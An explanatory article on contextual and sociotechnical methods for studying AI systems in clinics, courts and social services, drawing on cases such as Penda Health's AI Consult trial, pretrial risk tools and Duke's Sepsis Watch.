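# Methods for analysing AI systems as part of institutions and power relations

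## What it means to study an AI system in its social setting

The contextual study of AI examines an AI system in the setting where people build or use it, such as a clinic, a court or a welfare office. It complements the more familiar benchmark testing, in which researchers give a system a fixed set of questions and count the right answers. Its methods come mostly from anthropology, sociology, political science and safety engineering. All of them are based on the idea that the good or harm an AI system does depends partly on the organisation around it and on who in that organisation can overrule the system.

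An AI system's test scores can differ greatly from its results in use. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) note in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now often outperform physicians on medical benchmarks. In 2025 Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, used one of these models in a tool called AI Consult. The tool checks the notes that a clinical officer (a practitioner with three years of training) types during a visit. If it detects a serious problem, it shows a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before going on. It ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model (Michigan Public, 2026).

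Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 of Penda's officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,347 patients. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of those cases and partly in another 57.3%. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. A modest benefit remains possible, because the estimate favoured the tool after adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, but the margin of error still included no effect. A better model could improve the few bad alerts but would not by itself change how officers responded to the good ones.

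People can benefit greatly from accurate advice and still do worse than if they had followed all of it. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits on difficult questions about food assistance. Unaided, the caseworkers got 49% right. With suggestions that the researchers had fixed at 96–100% accuracy, they got 76%, at least 20 points below what they would have scored by copying every suggestion. The experiment used test questions rather than live cases, so it isolates one step, how trained people respond to advice.

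### The basic terms

A *model* is the trained software component that turns inputs into outputs, considered apart from its use. GPT-4o is a model, and Penda could replace it with another without changing the rest of AI Consult.

A *sociotechnical system* is a model together with the people, organisations, rules and equipment that jointly produce an outcome. In the Nairobi clinics, it includes the records software, the officers, the managers who coach them, the national treatment guidelines and the pharmacy where the patient goes next. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, regard analysis of the whole system as a complement to technical analysis, which is still needed to find out whether the code works.

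Researchers now use the word "sociotechnical" in different ways. In *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) report early findings from a literature review. Some writers use the word mainly to make a technical product look legitimate, while others use it to change how engineers design things or to criticise the interests behind them. Even technical researchers have different dangers in mind when they use it. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) associate AI safety with extinction, fairness research with inequality, and work on autonomous machines with accidents. They argue that all these fields postpone dealing with some social risks, even as they avoid the known "abstraction traps", the mistakes that come from leaving social context out of a technical problem.

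An *institution* is a lasting set of rules and roles, formal or informal, that structures what people do. For example, a court's bail procedure determines who may release a defendant, on what information, and who can review the decision.

*Power* is the capacity to decide for others, to set the agenda for decisions, or to shape what others take for granted. A government eligibility worker can refuse a household food assistance, whereas the nonprofit caseworker who helps with the application can only advise. Penda's managers set the agenda when they chose the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved as their main measure of how officers used the tool. Shaping what people take for granted is harder to observe. It would be happening in the clinics if officers came to equate a green tick with good care.

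A *social practice* is a shared, routine way of doing something. Some of Penda's officers habitually wrote up their notes after the patient had moved on. Korom and colleagues report that, as a result, a patient might already be collecting medicine when the tool first checked the prescription. In such a case, the model's output was correct but came too late to be of much use.

### Outcomes depend on the setting

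People who call AI "sociotechnical" may be making a causal claim (outcomes depend on the setting), a methodological claim (research must therefore look at the setting) or a political claim (technical choices affect who has an advantage). Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The causal claim is the oldest, and the term "socio-technical" comes from it. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London was looking for working practices that might raise industrial output without much capital. Coal was a particular worry because productivity was not keeping up with mechanisation and absenteeism averaged 20%. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported on a new seam. In the conventional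 parts of the pit, which used mechanised "longwall" working, each man had a single task and supervisors coordinated the work. In the new seam, small groups swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. Absenteeism there was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high. Trist concluded that machinery does not determine a single way of organising work, and that performance depends on the fit between the people and the equipment.

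Chen and Metcalf describe the case a little differently, as one in which new machines broke up stable teams. Trist's version matters more for the causal claim because it describes mechanised mining under two forms of organisation in the same pit. The comparison was still loose, because the technique changed along with the organisation when better roof control allowed a different layout in the new seam. Trist, Higgin and colleagues later studied pits in North West Durham that used various mining methods at different levels of mechanisation.

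Penda's clinics provide a more recent comparison, with the model held constant. Before the trial, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult, and had physicians rate a sample of the notes without knowing which group they came from. In the first month, when officers had little support beyond initial training, those with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors, a difference that chance could explain. Managers then began coaching officers and showing them how their handling of red alerts compared with their colleagues'. Over the next seven weeks the reduction was 12.7%. The coaching may explain the larger reduction, but nobody randomised it, Penda's engineers had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.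 The result makes it likely that something other than the model mattered, but doesn't establish what it was.

Evidence from a benefits setting is more limited. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* evaluation, which included a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles, found that use tended to decline and that adoption needed continuing support from the organisation.

The clearest evidence against the causal claim would be a model that gave much the same results in organisations with quite different staffing, training and rules. Agweyu and colleagues found little variation between clinics, with estimates leaning in the tool's favour at 14 of the 16. However, a single company ran all the clinics with the same records system, so they were alike in many of the respects that the claim is about. The claim also needs to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false,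 for example "late note-taking reduces the benefit of alerts" rather than "the setting matters".

### Research has to look at the setting

Staffing and habits may change an AI system's results, but that alone does not show that researchers must observe the system where it is used. They would not need to if software logs, simulations or a well-designed test captured those effects.

Penda's experience suggests why this is often not enough. Its logs showed that, early on, officers whose software displayed red alerts left them unresolved almost as often as officers whose software hid them. The logs could not show whether officers were missing the alerts, not reading them or disagreeing with them. Penda's staff then shadowed officers at every clinic and found that responses were arriving too slowly when many officers used the tool at once, a fault that testing before launch had not revealed.

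Written records can also mislead because better notes do not necessarily mean better health. In the later trial, reviewers of 2,000 sets of notes found that officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. A study of the notes alone would have reported a clear success, but patients' outcomes did not differ significantly between the groups. Since few patients in either group had a treatment failure, the trial could have missed a small effect.

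Anthropologists were arguing for observing people as they use machines long before language models existed. Lucy Suchman, working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of people trying to use a photocopier with a built-in help system, and published the results in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). The designers had assumed that a user follows a plan, and that the machine could infer the user's place in it from button presses and similar signals. Suchman compared what the users said and did with the small part of it that the machine could detect. The recordings revealed a kind of failure that could not be detected from the machine's signals alone. When users misunderstood an instruction, their next action could look like a correct step, and the machine would carry on while the confusion grew.

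From the 1980s, Diana Forsythe did fieldwork among the developers of expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. In essays later collected as *Studying Those Who Study Us* (2001), she argued that the developers treated expertise as something to extract from a specialist in interviews, and so left out much of the unspoken and collective work that expertise relied on. In a system meant to inform migraine patients, she found that the explanations reflected doctors' ideas of what patients should know more than the questions patients had. Testing whether the program applied its rules correctly would not have revealed this, because the problem was in the choice of rules.

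The methodological claim would weaken if evidence gathered at a distance regularly gave the same answers as evidence gathered on site, at lower cost. Researchers can check this. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison possible in its study of two Nigerian clinics. Physicians on site examined and treated the same patients as the health workers, and academic physicians later reviewed some of the notes. The claim does not favour observation over statistics, since a randomised trial in working clinics is also a contextual study.

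### Technical choices distribute advantage

In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that the design of a device can settle a dispute within a community, much as a law can. He defined politics as arrangements of power and authority, and the activities that take place within them. He also argued that some technologies require or strongly favour particular political relationships, though he thought this stronger claim was much harder to establish.

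Winner's best-known example is the two hundred or so low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. Winner relied on Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, the city's master builder, and wrote that Moses had the bridges built too low for buses in order to keep poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly used public transport, away from the public park at Jones Beach.

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, disputed the story about Moses's bridges. Parkways across the United States excluded buses and commercial vehicles anyway, with apparently one exception, and other roads led to the Long Island beaches. The evidence for Moses's intention consisted of two conversations that Caro recorded decades later. Joerges called Moses "an undemocratic scoundrel" but objected that a parable had replaced history. The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper wrote a reply, which Joerges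 answered in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999). Historians of American planning reject the bridge story, according to the Canadian Centre for Architecture's *Talking About Devious Design*, though scholars of technology still often cite it.

The dispute shows how to test a claim that a design has political effects. The claim fails if a different design would have distributed the gains and losses in the same way. While buses were banned, higher bridges would not have let any through, so the ban was what excluded them. One could argue that low bridges would have made the ban expensive to reverse, but that is a separate argument about how long an exclusion lasts.

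Winner's less famous example, the mechanical tomato harvester, withstands scrutiny better. University of California researchers developed the machine, which cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton but was priced at more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner stressed that nobody had planned this, so the example does not depend on anyone's hidden motives. Its weakness is that the grower figures only compare before with after, so they cannot show how many small farms would have survived with a cheaper machine, or with none.

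AI tools involve the same kind of choices, which are often small. When Penda tested AI Consult, red alerts kept appearing for details missing from the patient's history. The team relaxed the threshold because officers would have had to change how they took notes too much to act on every alert. This spared the officers work and interruptions, but patients bore the risk if the missing details mattered.

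Six methods turn these claims into questions that a researcher can investigate, and many studies combine several of them.

| Method | Question it answers | Evidence it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the boundary of the system | Which people, rules and equipment belong in the analysis? | Design documents, maps of the work process, interviews |
| Ethnography | What do people actually do with the system? | Long observation, field notes, conversations |
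| Institutional analysis | Which rules govern its use, on paper and in practice? | Laws, contracts, procedures, staff accounts |
| Power analysis | Who decides, who gains and who can object? | Budgets, purchasing records, appeals, testimony from people subject to the decisions |
| Case study and process tracing | How did this particular outcome come about? | Dated documents, logs, interviews, checks on rival explanations |
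| Hazard analysis | Which states of the whole system could lead to a loss? | Diagrams of who controls what, operating rules, accident reports |

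## Deciding what counts as part of the system

Anyone who studies an AI system has to decide where the system ends. In the Nairobi trial, AI Consult looked more or less successful depending on whether the researchers examined the alerts, the notes or the patients, though each result is correct for the boundary chosen.

Werner Ulrich, in *A Brief Introduction to CSH*, calls such decisions boundary judgments. He developed critical systems heuristics (CSH) in the 1980s as a method for questioning them. In his account, a boundary judgment determines which observations and values count as relevant. A claim of improvement therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the whole system, because a change that helps one part can make the whole worse. Ulrich (2022) also describes every boundary as partial, both because it covers only some of what one could consider and because it serves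 some parties better than others.

### Three frames for one tool

Selbst, boyd and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to research on fairness in machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). Most researchers in that field drew the boundary around the model, its inputs and its outputs, and tried to guarantee fairness inside it. Selbst and colleagues call this a category error because they see fairness as a property of systems such as criminal justice or employment, in which the tool is only one part. Their main example is pretrial risk assessment software, which estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date if released. They describe three places to draw the boundary, which they call frames.

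The *algorithmic frame* contains the model. A researcher using this frame asks how accurately the model predicts, both on its training data and on new data of the same kind. The researcher takes the choice of data and outcome as given, though they were often chosen because they were available. Fairness can't be defined in this frame because the only goal is a good match between inputs and labels.

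The *data frame* treats the inputs and outputs as part of the system, so that a researcher can question them. She can add demographic information, correct the training data, or constrain the model so that it treats groups similarly. Much of the work on fair machine learning uses this frame.

The *sociotechnical frame* adds the people and organisations that turn an output into an outcome. The tool predicts missed court dates, but a judge decides whether a defendant is released, given bail or detained.

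Suppose a tool recommends detaining 20 of 100 people in each of two groups. The judge accepts every recommendation for the first group. For the second, the judge accepts the 20 detention recommendations but also detains a quarter of the 80 people the tool recommended releasing. The court therefore detains 20 people from the first group and 40 from the second. In the algorithmic frame, the tool's accuracy is unchanged. In the data frame, its recommendations are still equal across the groups, and the vendor can truthfully say so. The difference is visible only in the sociotechnical frame, which includes the judge's decisions.

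More generally, let *r* be the share of people the tool recommends detaining, *a* the share of those whom the judge releases anyway, and *b* the share of release recommendations that the judge turns into detentions. The detention rate is then

*d* = *r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)*b*.

For the second group, this gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. At equal override rates, overriding the more common recommendation affects more people. If the tool recommends release for 80 people and detention for 20, reversing a quarter of the releases changes the outcome for 20 people, while reversing a quarter of the detentions changes it for 5.

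The judge's discretion breaks this guarantee when it is used differently for different groups. If the judge had overridden the same shares in both groups, the detention rates would have stayed equal. Selbst and colleagues also point out that a vendor's guarantee holds for particular cut-offs between low, medium and high risk, so a judge who is in effect stricter than those cut-offs may produce a disparity that the vendor never tested for. They report, too, that judges follow such scores inconsistently.

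These figures do not show that the judge was wrong, because the judge may have known about something the tool could not take into account, such as a threat to a witness. An audit that includes the judge can also show that the judge reduced a disparity. If the tool had recommended detaining 20 people in one group and 40 in the other, a judge who released half of the 40 would have equalised the outcome, but an audit of the tool alone would still have reported a disparity.

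### Five traps

Computer scientists rely on abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs so that others can use it without knowing what is inside. Selbst and colleagues identify five ways abstraction goes wrong when the goal is social.

The *framing trap* is the failure to model the whole system that a criterion such as fairness is supposed to apply to. The vendor in the court example makes this mistake when it promises equal treatment because the recommendations are equal.

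Designers fall into the *portability trap* when they reuse a tool built for one social setting in another where its assumptions no longer hold. Selbst and colleagues illustrate it with Madeleine Akrich's research on light bulbs and generators that engineers developed in France for use in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity, and the equipment failed. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) makes the same point about a hiring system that equalises false positives, so that it wrongly selects people at the same rate in every group. Even if that is the right standard for hiring, it may not make the system fair in another setting. Even two courts in the same country may differ enough that a tool designed for one is unsuitable for the other.

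Avoiding the framing trap makes a tool harder to reuse elsewhere. A model that accounts for how one court's judges behave is fitted to that court. This is a drawback, because the appeal of software is that many organisations can share the cost of building and testing it.

The *formalism trap* is treating a mathematical definition of a word like "fair" as its full meaning. No such definition can capture everything people mean by the word, because fairness can depend on procedure and context, and because people legitimately disagree about it. For example, under the 80% rule, a guideline in American employment law, it is a warning sign if one group's hiring rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. Computer scientists turned this rule into a formula for discrimination, but in law it is only the first step, and the formula omits the arguments that follow. The employer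 can argue that its hiring test is related to the job, and the applicant can reply that an equally effective and less discriminatory test was available.

Mathematics also cannot settle which errors matter most. When a résumé screen wrongly rejects an applicant, that person loses the chance of a job, but when it wrongly passes one, the employer wastes an interview. A person whom a pretrial court's tool wrongly rates as dangerous may go to jail. Andrus and colleagues think that research on AI safety and on autonomous machines is as prone to this trap as fairness research. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argue that formal methods alone cannot resolve what "safe" means for a given system, and that the people affected have to deliberate about it. Formulas are still useful, since the disparity in the court example is visible only because somebody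 defined a rate and counted. Selbst and colleagues accept this, and suggest treating each definition as an answer to a particular group's problem.

Introducing a tool can change the behaviour and values of the people around it, and overlooking this is the *ripple effect trap*. When two otherwise identical hospitals acquired CT scanners, the sociologist Steve Barley found that the machines became a resource in an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who would run them and interpret the results. Values can shift too. Selbst and colleagues list at least seven reasons for punishing an offender, including deterrence and rehabilitation. A risk score used in sentencing is relevant to only one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets, and judges who see it every day may come to give that reason more weight.

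The *solutionism trap* is the failure to consider that the best remedy may not involve technology. If a government wants fewer people in jail before trial, it could release people charged with non-violent crimes by default, without using a risk score. A designer who starts from the tool and gradually adds context never reaches this option.

The evidence for the traps comes from examples and sociological theory, and the 2019 paper does not measure how common they are. The traps work best as questions to ask about a project. Selbst and colleagues suggest asking them in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything, because if the answer is no, the other four questions are unnecessary.

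### A procedure for drawing the boundary

Knowing the five traps is not enough to decide where to draw the system's boundary. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, recommends starting from the harm and working back to whatever jointly produces it. AI safety work often goes in the other direction, from a model's capability to what might go wrong. Combining the essay's approach with Selbst and colleagues' advice to state which parts of the system are in focus gives a four-step procedure.

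1. **Name the outcome of concern.** Give it a unit and a population. "Bias in the tool" is too loose. "The share of arrested people in each group whom the court detains before trial" is specific enough.
2. **Trace back who and what can change it.** The judge signs the order. Before that, the tool produces a score, officials set the cut-offs, a legislature writes the bail law, and a defence lawyer may contest the recommendation.
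3. **Include those people, rules and components.** For each one, note what evidence would show its influence, such as a log of overrides for the judge.
4. **Record what is left out, and why.** Add what would bring it back in, for example a change in the bail law.

The wording of the outcome in the first step largely determines what counts as part of the system. With the outcome above, the police are outside the boundary, because the analysis begins with people already under arrest. If the outcome is instead the share of each group's *residents* whom the court detains, police decisions about whom to arrest belong in the analysis. Suppose the first group has 10,000 residents and the second 5,000, with 100 arrests in each. The court detains 0.2% of the first group and 0.8% of the second, so the twofold gap becomes fourfold. The increase comes from the arrest rates, which are 1% of residents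 in the first group and 2% in the second, and not from the judge. If the judge had accepted every recommendation, the gap among residents would still have been twofold.

The Knight essay applies the same approach to sexual images made or shared without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated fakes. The developer of an image model is an obvious part of the system, but tracing back also leads to the firms that assemble training data, the sites that host software for making fakes, the payment companies that serve sellers, the search engines that lead people to the images and the platforms that carry them. Including these actors changes who should do what, because a company that assembles a dataset can filter it once for every model trained on it, whereas each developer would have to repeat the filtering. Groups that represent victims are better placed than dataset companies or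 developers to judge which images are abusive.

A narrow boundary would still have covered something important in this case, because a fake image is itself a harm and the developer can block many such outputs. The essay accepts this and treats model tests as necessary but insufficient. Its evidence is mainly voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from companies, and recent federal laws. This evidence shows that many actors can intervene, but not how much abuse each intervention prevents.

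Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on safety engineering to suggest a different test. The boundary should include the accident-related conditions over which designers have some control, because designers can turn those into requirements. His example is predictive policing, in which software estimates where crime is likely. Even if developers adjust the model until its outputs pass a fairness test, officers may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. Those arrests then become new training data, and the bias returns. To find this loop, the analyst has to include both the source of the data and the setting in which officers use the predictions.

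Control is a sensible criterion for an engineer, but it could leave out a bail law that the vendor cannot change and that decides most cases. Dobbe addresses this by also analysing the institutions that oversee the system as part of hazard analysis. Tracing back from the outcome includes the law from the start, so it suits a legislature or a court better than a vendor.

### Lists of components

Other researchers define a sociotechnical system by listing the kinds of parts it contains. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, start with technologies, human agents and institutions, meaning social rules rather than organisations. They add two parts specific to AI: artificial agents, which adapt to their surroundings on their own, and the technical rules that regulate how those agents interact. Donta (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, lists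 the parts of systems that plan and act with some autonomy. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives another list in a discussion of software that estimates house prices.

| Work | Parts it lists | What the list would add to a study of the tool in court |
|---|---|---|
| Dobbe | AI artefacts, human agents, institutions | The judge and the bail law |
| Kudina and van de Poel | Technologies, human agents, institutions, artificial agents, technical rules | Any software that adapts by itself, and the rules coded into it |
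| Donta | Algorithms, data, organisational practices, regulatory frameworks, social norms | Arrest records, and what the court regards as normal |
| *Measuring the Machine* | AI models, organisations, social structures, individuals, industry norms | The vendor, and the customs of its trade |

The lists overlap a good deal, but their differences can matter. Donta's list has no separate entry for people, so it would include the judge only as part of an organisational practice, and an analyst using it might miss one judge who behaves unlike the rest. Dobbe's list has no separate entry for data, although his policing example depends on it.

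A list is useful for catching omissions after the tracing is done, but it is a poor place to begin. Every AI system has some data, people and norms, and the list does not distinguish the ones that affect the outcome from the ones that don't. *The Missing Variable* (2025) is even further from providing a boundary rule, because it characterises sociotechnical systems by interdependence, complexity, emergence, non-linearity and adaptability. These properties describe how parts behave together without identifying the parts.

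Tracing can also reveal parts of the system that are easy to leave off a list. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2026) argues that people who do not understand an AI system's output need a human expert to ask, and that a better interface is not enough. In the court example, this expert would be someone who can tell the judge what a score of seven means. If no such person exists, the analysis should include that gap too.

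### Whether the boundary can stop growing

Critics can reasonably object that "sociotechnical" is too vague to guide research, and that once a system includes judges, laws and social norms, it is unclear what to leave out. Some advocates of the term concede much of this. Mehrotra and colleagues searched three academic databases in October 2024 and found 1,525 articles to screen. They provisionally conclude that the term has become "simultaneously ubiquitous and hollow". Some scholars use it for the relation between technology and the people involved, others for technology and values, and others for technology and institutions. In the shallowest use, developers attach a checklist of social considerations to a finished product. The more critical writers offer theory that can be hard to turn into any alternative design. The screening was still under way, and the early results do not show how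 common each use is.

Chen and Metcalf also find that official documents sometimes leave the term undefined, and that some technologists have arguably used it to dismiss social problems as somebody else's job. They answer that the term refers to an empirical method and is not a synonym for "messy". This fairly describes the best work, but it gives researchers no rule for when to stop adding things to the system. The maps in *Measuring the Machine* mark a "porous boundary" with a dotted line, which allows for outside influences but leaves the same difficulty.

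Selbst and colleagues give a partial rule for when to stop expanding the system. They accept that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction, and recommend a boundary around at least one technical and one social element, which sets a minimum but no maximum. The procedure above implies a stronger rule: the analyst stops when nothing left outside the boundary could plausibly change the conclusion.

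Suppose an analyst concludes that the court detains the two groups at unequal rates, 20 against 40. If defence lawyers could at most persuade the judge to reverse two of the extra detentions, the figures would be 20 and 38. The conclusion would still hold, so the analyst can leave the lawyers out and record the reason. Suppose the analyst instead concludes that the judge's discretion caused the gap. If a statute required detention in 15 of the 20 overridden cases, the judge freely chose only 5 of them. This conclusion fails even though the counts are the same, so the analyst has to include the statute.

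The rule therefore stops the boundary from growing, provided that the analyst has stated a conclusion. However, the analyst needs a rough estimate of each influence before studying it, and may guess badly. Small omissions can also add up. Ten influences worth two detentions each, all in the same direction, would account for the whole gap of 20, so the analyst should apply the rule to all the omissions together as well as to each one. Ripple effects take time to appear, so a boundary that was adequate when a court adopted the tool may be too narrow two years later.

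A stopping rule also doesn't determine which outcome to study. A vendor might prefer to study the rate of recommendations, a court the number of missed hearings, and a defendants' group the number of nights people spend in jail. All three could follow the procedure flawlessly and still draw different boundaries. Ulrich's *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) treats the choice of which boundary to act on as a question of legitimacy, not validity. The analyst's job is to make that choice visible so that a democratic process can decide which boundary to use.

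Tracing who can change an outcome may leave out people who bear its consequences but have little influence over it. Defendants, for example, can rarely change a court's detention rate. Ulrich and Reynolds, in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, distinguish "is" judgements from "ought" judgements. Using this distinction, an analyst can trace who does influence the outcome and ask separately who ought to. The analyst can put the second question to defendants before choosing an outcome to study.

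## Ethnography: observing how people work with an AI system

Drawing a boundary identifies the people whose actions matter, but it may reveal little about what they do during a shift. Ethnographers find out by observing a group's ordinary activity for a long time, often while taking part. The method suits AI systems that need a person to read and act on their outputs, because the software leaves much of that person's work unrecorded.

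One of the best-documented cases is Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death, and no single test confirms it. The developers describe the tool in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020). Every hour, a model trained on the hospital's own records scored each adult in the emergency department for risk of sepsis. An iPad showed patients who scored above 60% as red cards and those who already met the criteria for sepsis as black cards. A nurse from the rapid response team, who worked elsewhere in the hospital, watched the iPad and phoned the emergency physician about each red or black card. The physician decided whether to treat.

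The developers put a nurse between the model and the physician because an earlier warning system had failed. Its pop-up alerts had appeared more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of them.

### How an ethnographer works

An ethnographer begins by *choosing a site* where the activity happens often enough to observe. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist then at the research institute Data & Society, chose Duke, where one of the first deep learning models was about to enter routine emergency care. Studying one site gives depth, but the findings may not hold elsewhere. A guide at the hospital told Elish that seeing one academic hospital doesn't show you what others are like.

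The next step is *negotiating access*, and whoever grants it can affect what the researcher sees. Simonite (2020) reports in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that the developers at Duke asked Elish for help. This gave her access that an outsider would not normally get, but nurses and doctors might have taken her for part of the project and softened their complaints.

*Observing and taking part* can range from only watching to doing the job. An anthropologist can't treat emergency patients, so Elish shadowed the people who did. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) reports about 15 hours of observation and 20 hours of interviews from before the tool's launch.

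The observer *writes fieldnotes* during the shift or soon after it, and records what happened separately from what she thinks it meant. For example, a researcher sitting beside a nurse might write: "14:10, red card. Opens chart, reads triage note. Says blood result isn't back. Helps colleague with another patient. 14:52, phones." She would use a separate column for her guess that the nurse is reluctant to call.

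The software's log would show only a gap of 42 minutes. In an interview, the nurse might say that she phones about red cards straight away, because that is the rule and she remembers her day that way. The observer knows that she spent part of the time waiting for a laboratory and part of it on a colleague's patient. A manager with only the log might order retraining, which would not shorten the wait for the laboratory. Interviews are still necessary, because the observer cannot see why the nurse wanted the blood result before she called.

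Researchers turn notes into findings by *coding* them. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020) describes how Sandhu, Lin and colleagues coded their separate interviews with Duke's clinicians. They first gave each line of a transcript a short label close to the speaker's words, then grouped the labels into categories, and finally worked out how the categories were related. This is a version of grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the material rather than starting with a theory to test. In the invented fieldnote, the labels might be "reading before calling" and "waiting for a result", and the category "preparing to be questioned".

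The researcher then looks for cases that do not fit the pattern. If some nurses phone at once, she finds out how they differ from the others. They may already know the physician on duty. That would suggest that the others hesitate because they are calling a stranger, and that more training on the model would do little to help.

Finally, the researcher *states her own position* so that readers can allow for it. Elish described her work as a collaboration with the Duke team and named her funder, which was not Duke. She also quoted a comment from a project leader who had read a draft. She later co-authored the developers' paper.

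### How nurses carried the alerts to doctors

Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins published their full study, *Repairing Innovation*, in 2020. Hao reports in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that the study lasted two years. Sendak and colleagues report that it included 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators, and more than thirty hours of observation.

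The phone call was the difficult part. In most hospitals doctors direct nurses, but here a nurse who had not seen the patient had to call a senior physician, often a stranger, and suggest a diagnosis. One nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" A nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that some physicians asked whether the calls had to do with a lawsuit. Others wanted to know why the model had flagged a patient, but nobody could tell them. The developers had given explanations low priority and built none in, because the treatment for sepsis is much the same whatever causes it.

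The nurses found their own ways to make the calls acceptable. They read the patient's chart first so that they could discuss the case and not just pass on a score. They avoided shift changes, judged physicians' mood by asking how they were, and covered several patients in one call. Hao writes that they settled on a single call a day. Sandhu and colleagues, who interviewed the nurses, report only that they grouped patients by area of the department to reduce the number of calls. This second account is more plausible because the disease can develop within hours.

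Elish and Watkins call this *repair work*. A new technology breaks things in an organisation, such as expectations about who may call whom, and people have to mend them before the technology is useful. According to Data & Society's summary of the report, the rapid response nurses did most of the repair work, which is often hidden and undervalued. A hospital that bought the software without knowing about this work would probably not budget for it.

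Elish also found that staff had invented explanations for the scores. One nurse thought the system searched the records for keywords, which it did not. A doctor advised colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. Mark Sendak, one of the project's leaders, told Simonite that such findings were more concerning than expected. The team changed its training and documentation after feedback from the nurses.

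Repair does not always work. In *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, Minna Ruckenstein uses documents and discussions with doctors to study the aftermath of Apotti, a data management platform in Finnish healthcare. She describes persistent disruption in which staff made corrective clicks and workflow fixes that neither restored stability nor taught anyone much. Sepsis Watch had committed managers and developers nearby, so its repair work may not be typical.

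### Three accounts of the same habit

The developers, the ethnographers and the interviewers all noticed that nurses read the chart before phoning, but they judged the practice differently. Sendak and colleagues present it as an unplanned practice that helped the tool fit into clinical care, and as evidence that the project was right to respect professional discretion. Elish and Watkins regard it as skilled labour that the hospital needed but might easily overlook. Sandhu and colleagues report that nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in the record before they called, which used up some of the time that early detection was supposed to gain. They recommend that future programmes anticipate such delays to protect patient safety.

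The two accounts of the sepsis tool are compatible, but either one alone would give a lopsided picture. The developers' other paper, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020), reports that the hospital "successfully integrated" the tool. Sandhu and colleagues found more mixed views when they interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019, for 35 minutes on average. The nurses liked the tool and thought it was accurate. The physicians trusted it less, and several thought it would be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with less experience of sepsis. One said every phone call was "completely disruptive to workflow". The team afterwards stopped requiring nurses to call when a physician had already begun treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

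The agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if three unconnected teams had produced them. Elish advised Sandhu's team, and five of that team's nine members were named inventors of the model. Department leaders invited all 15 interviewees, four of whom had helped to develop the programme. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the findings too favourable. The physicians' complaints run against that likely bias, so they are fairly strong evidence. Sandhu and colleagues also acknowledge that they interviewed no patients.

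### What a test of accuracy would have missed

The model did well on the usual measure of performance, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test used six months of emergency visits that came after the model's training data. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the first the higher score about 94% of the time. But at the 60% cut-off, only 20% of the patients it flagged had sepsis or went on to develop it, so about four in five calls about red cards would be false alarms. A thorough accuracy test would include both figures, but it wouldn't show how busy physicians react to repeated false alarms.

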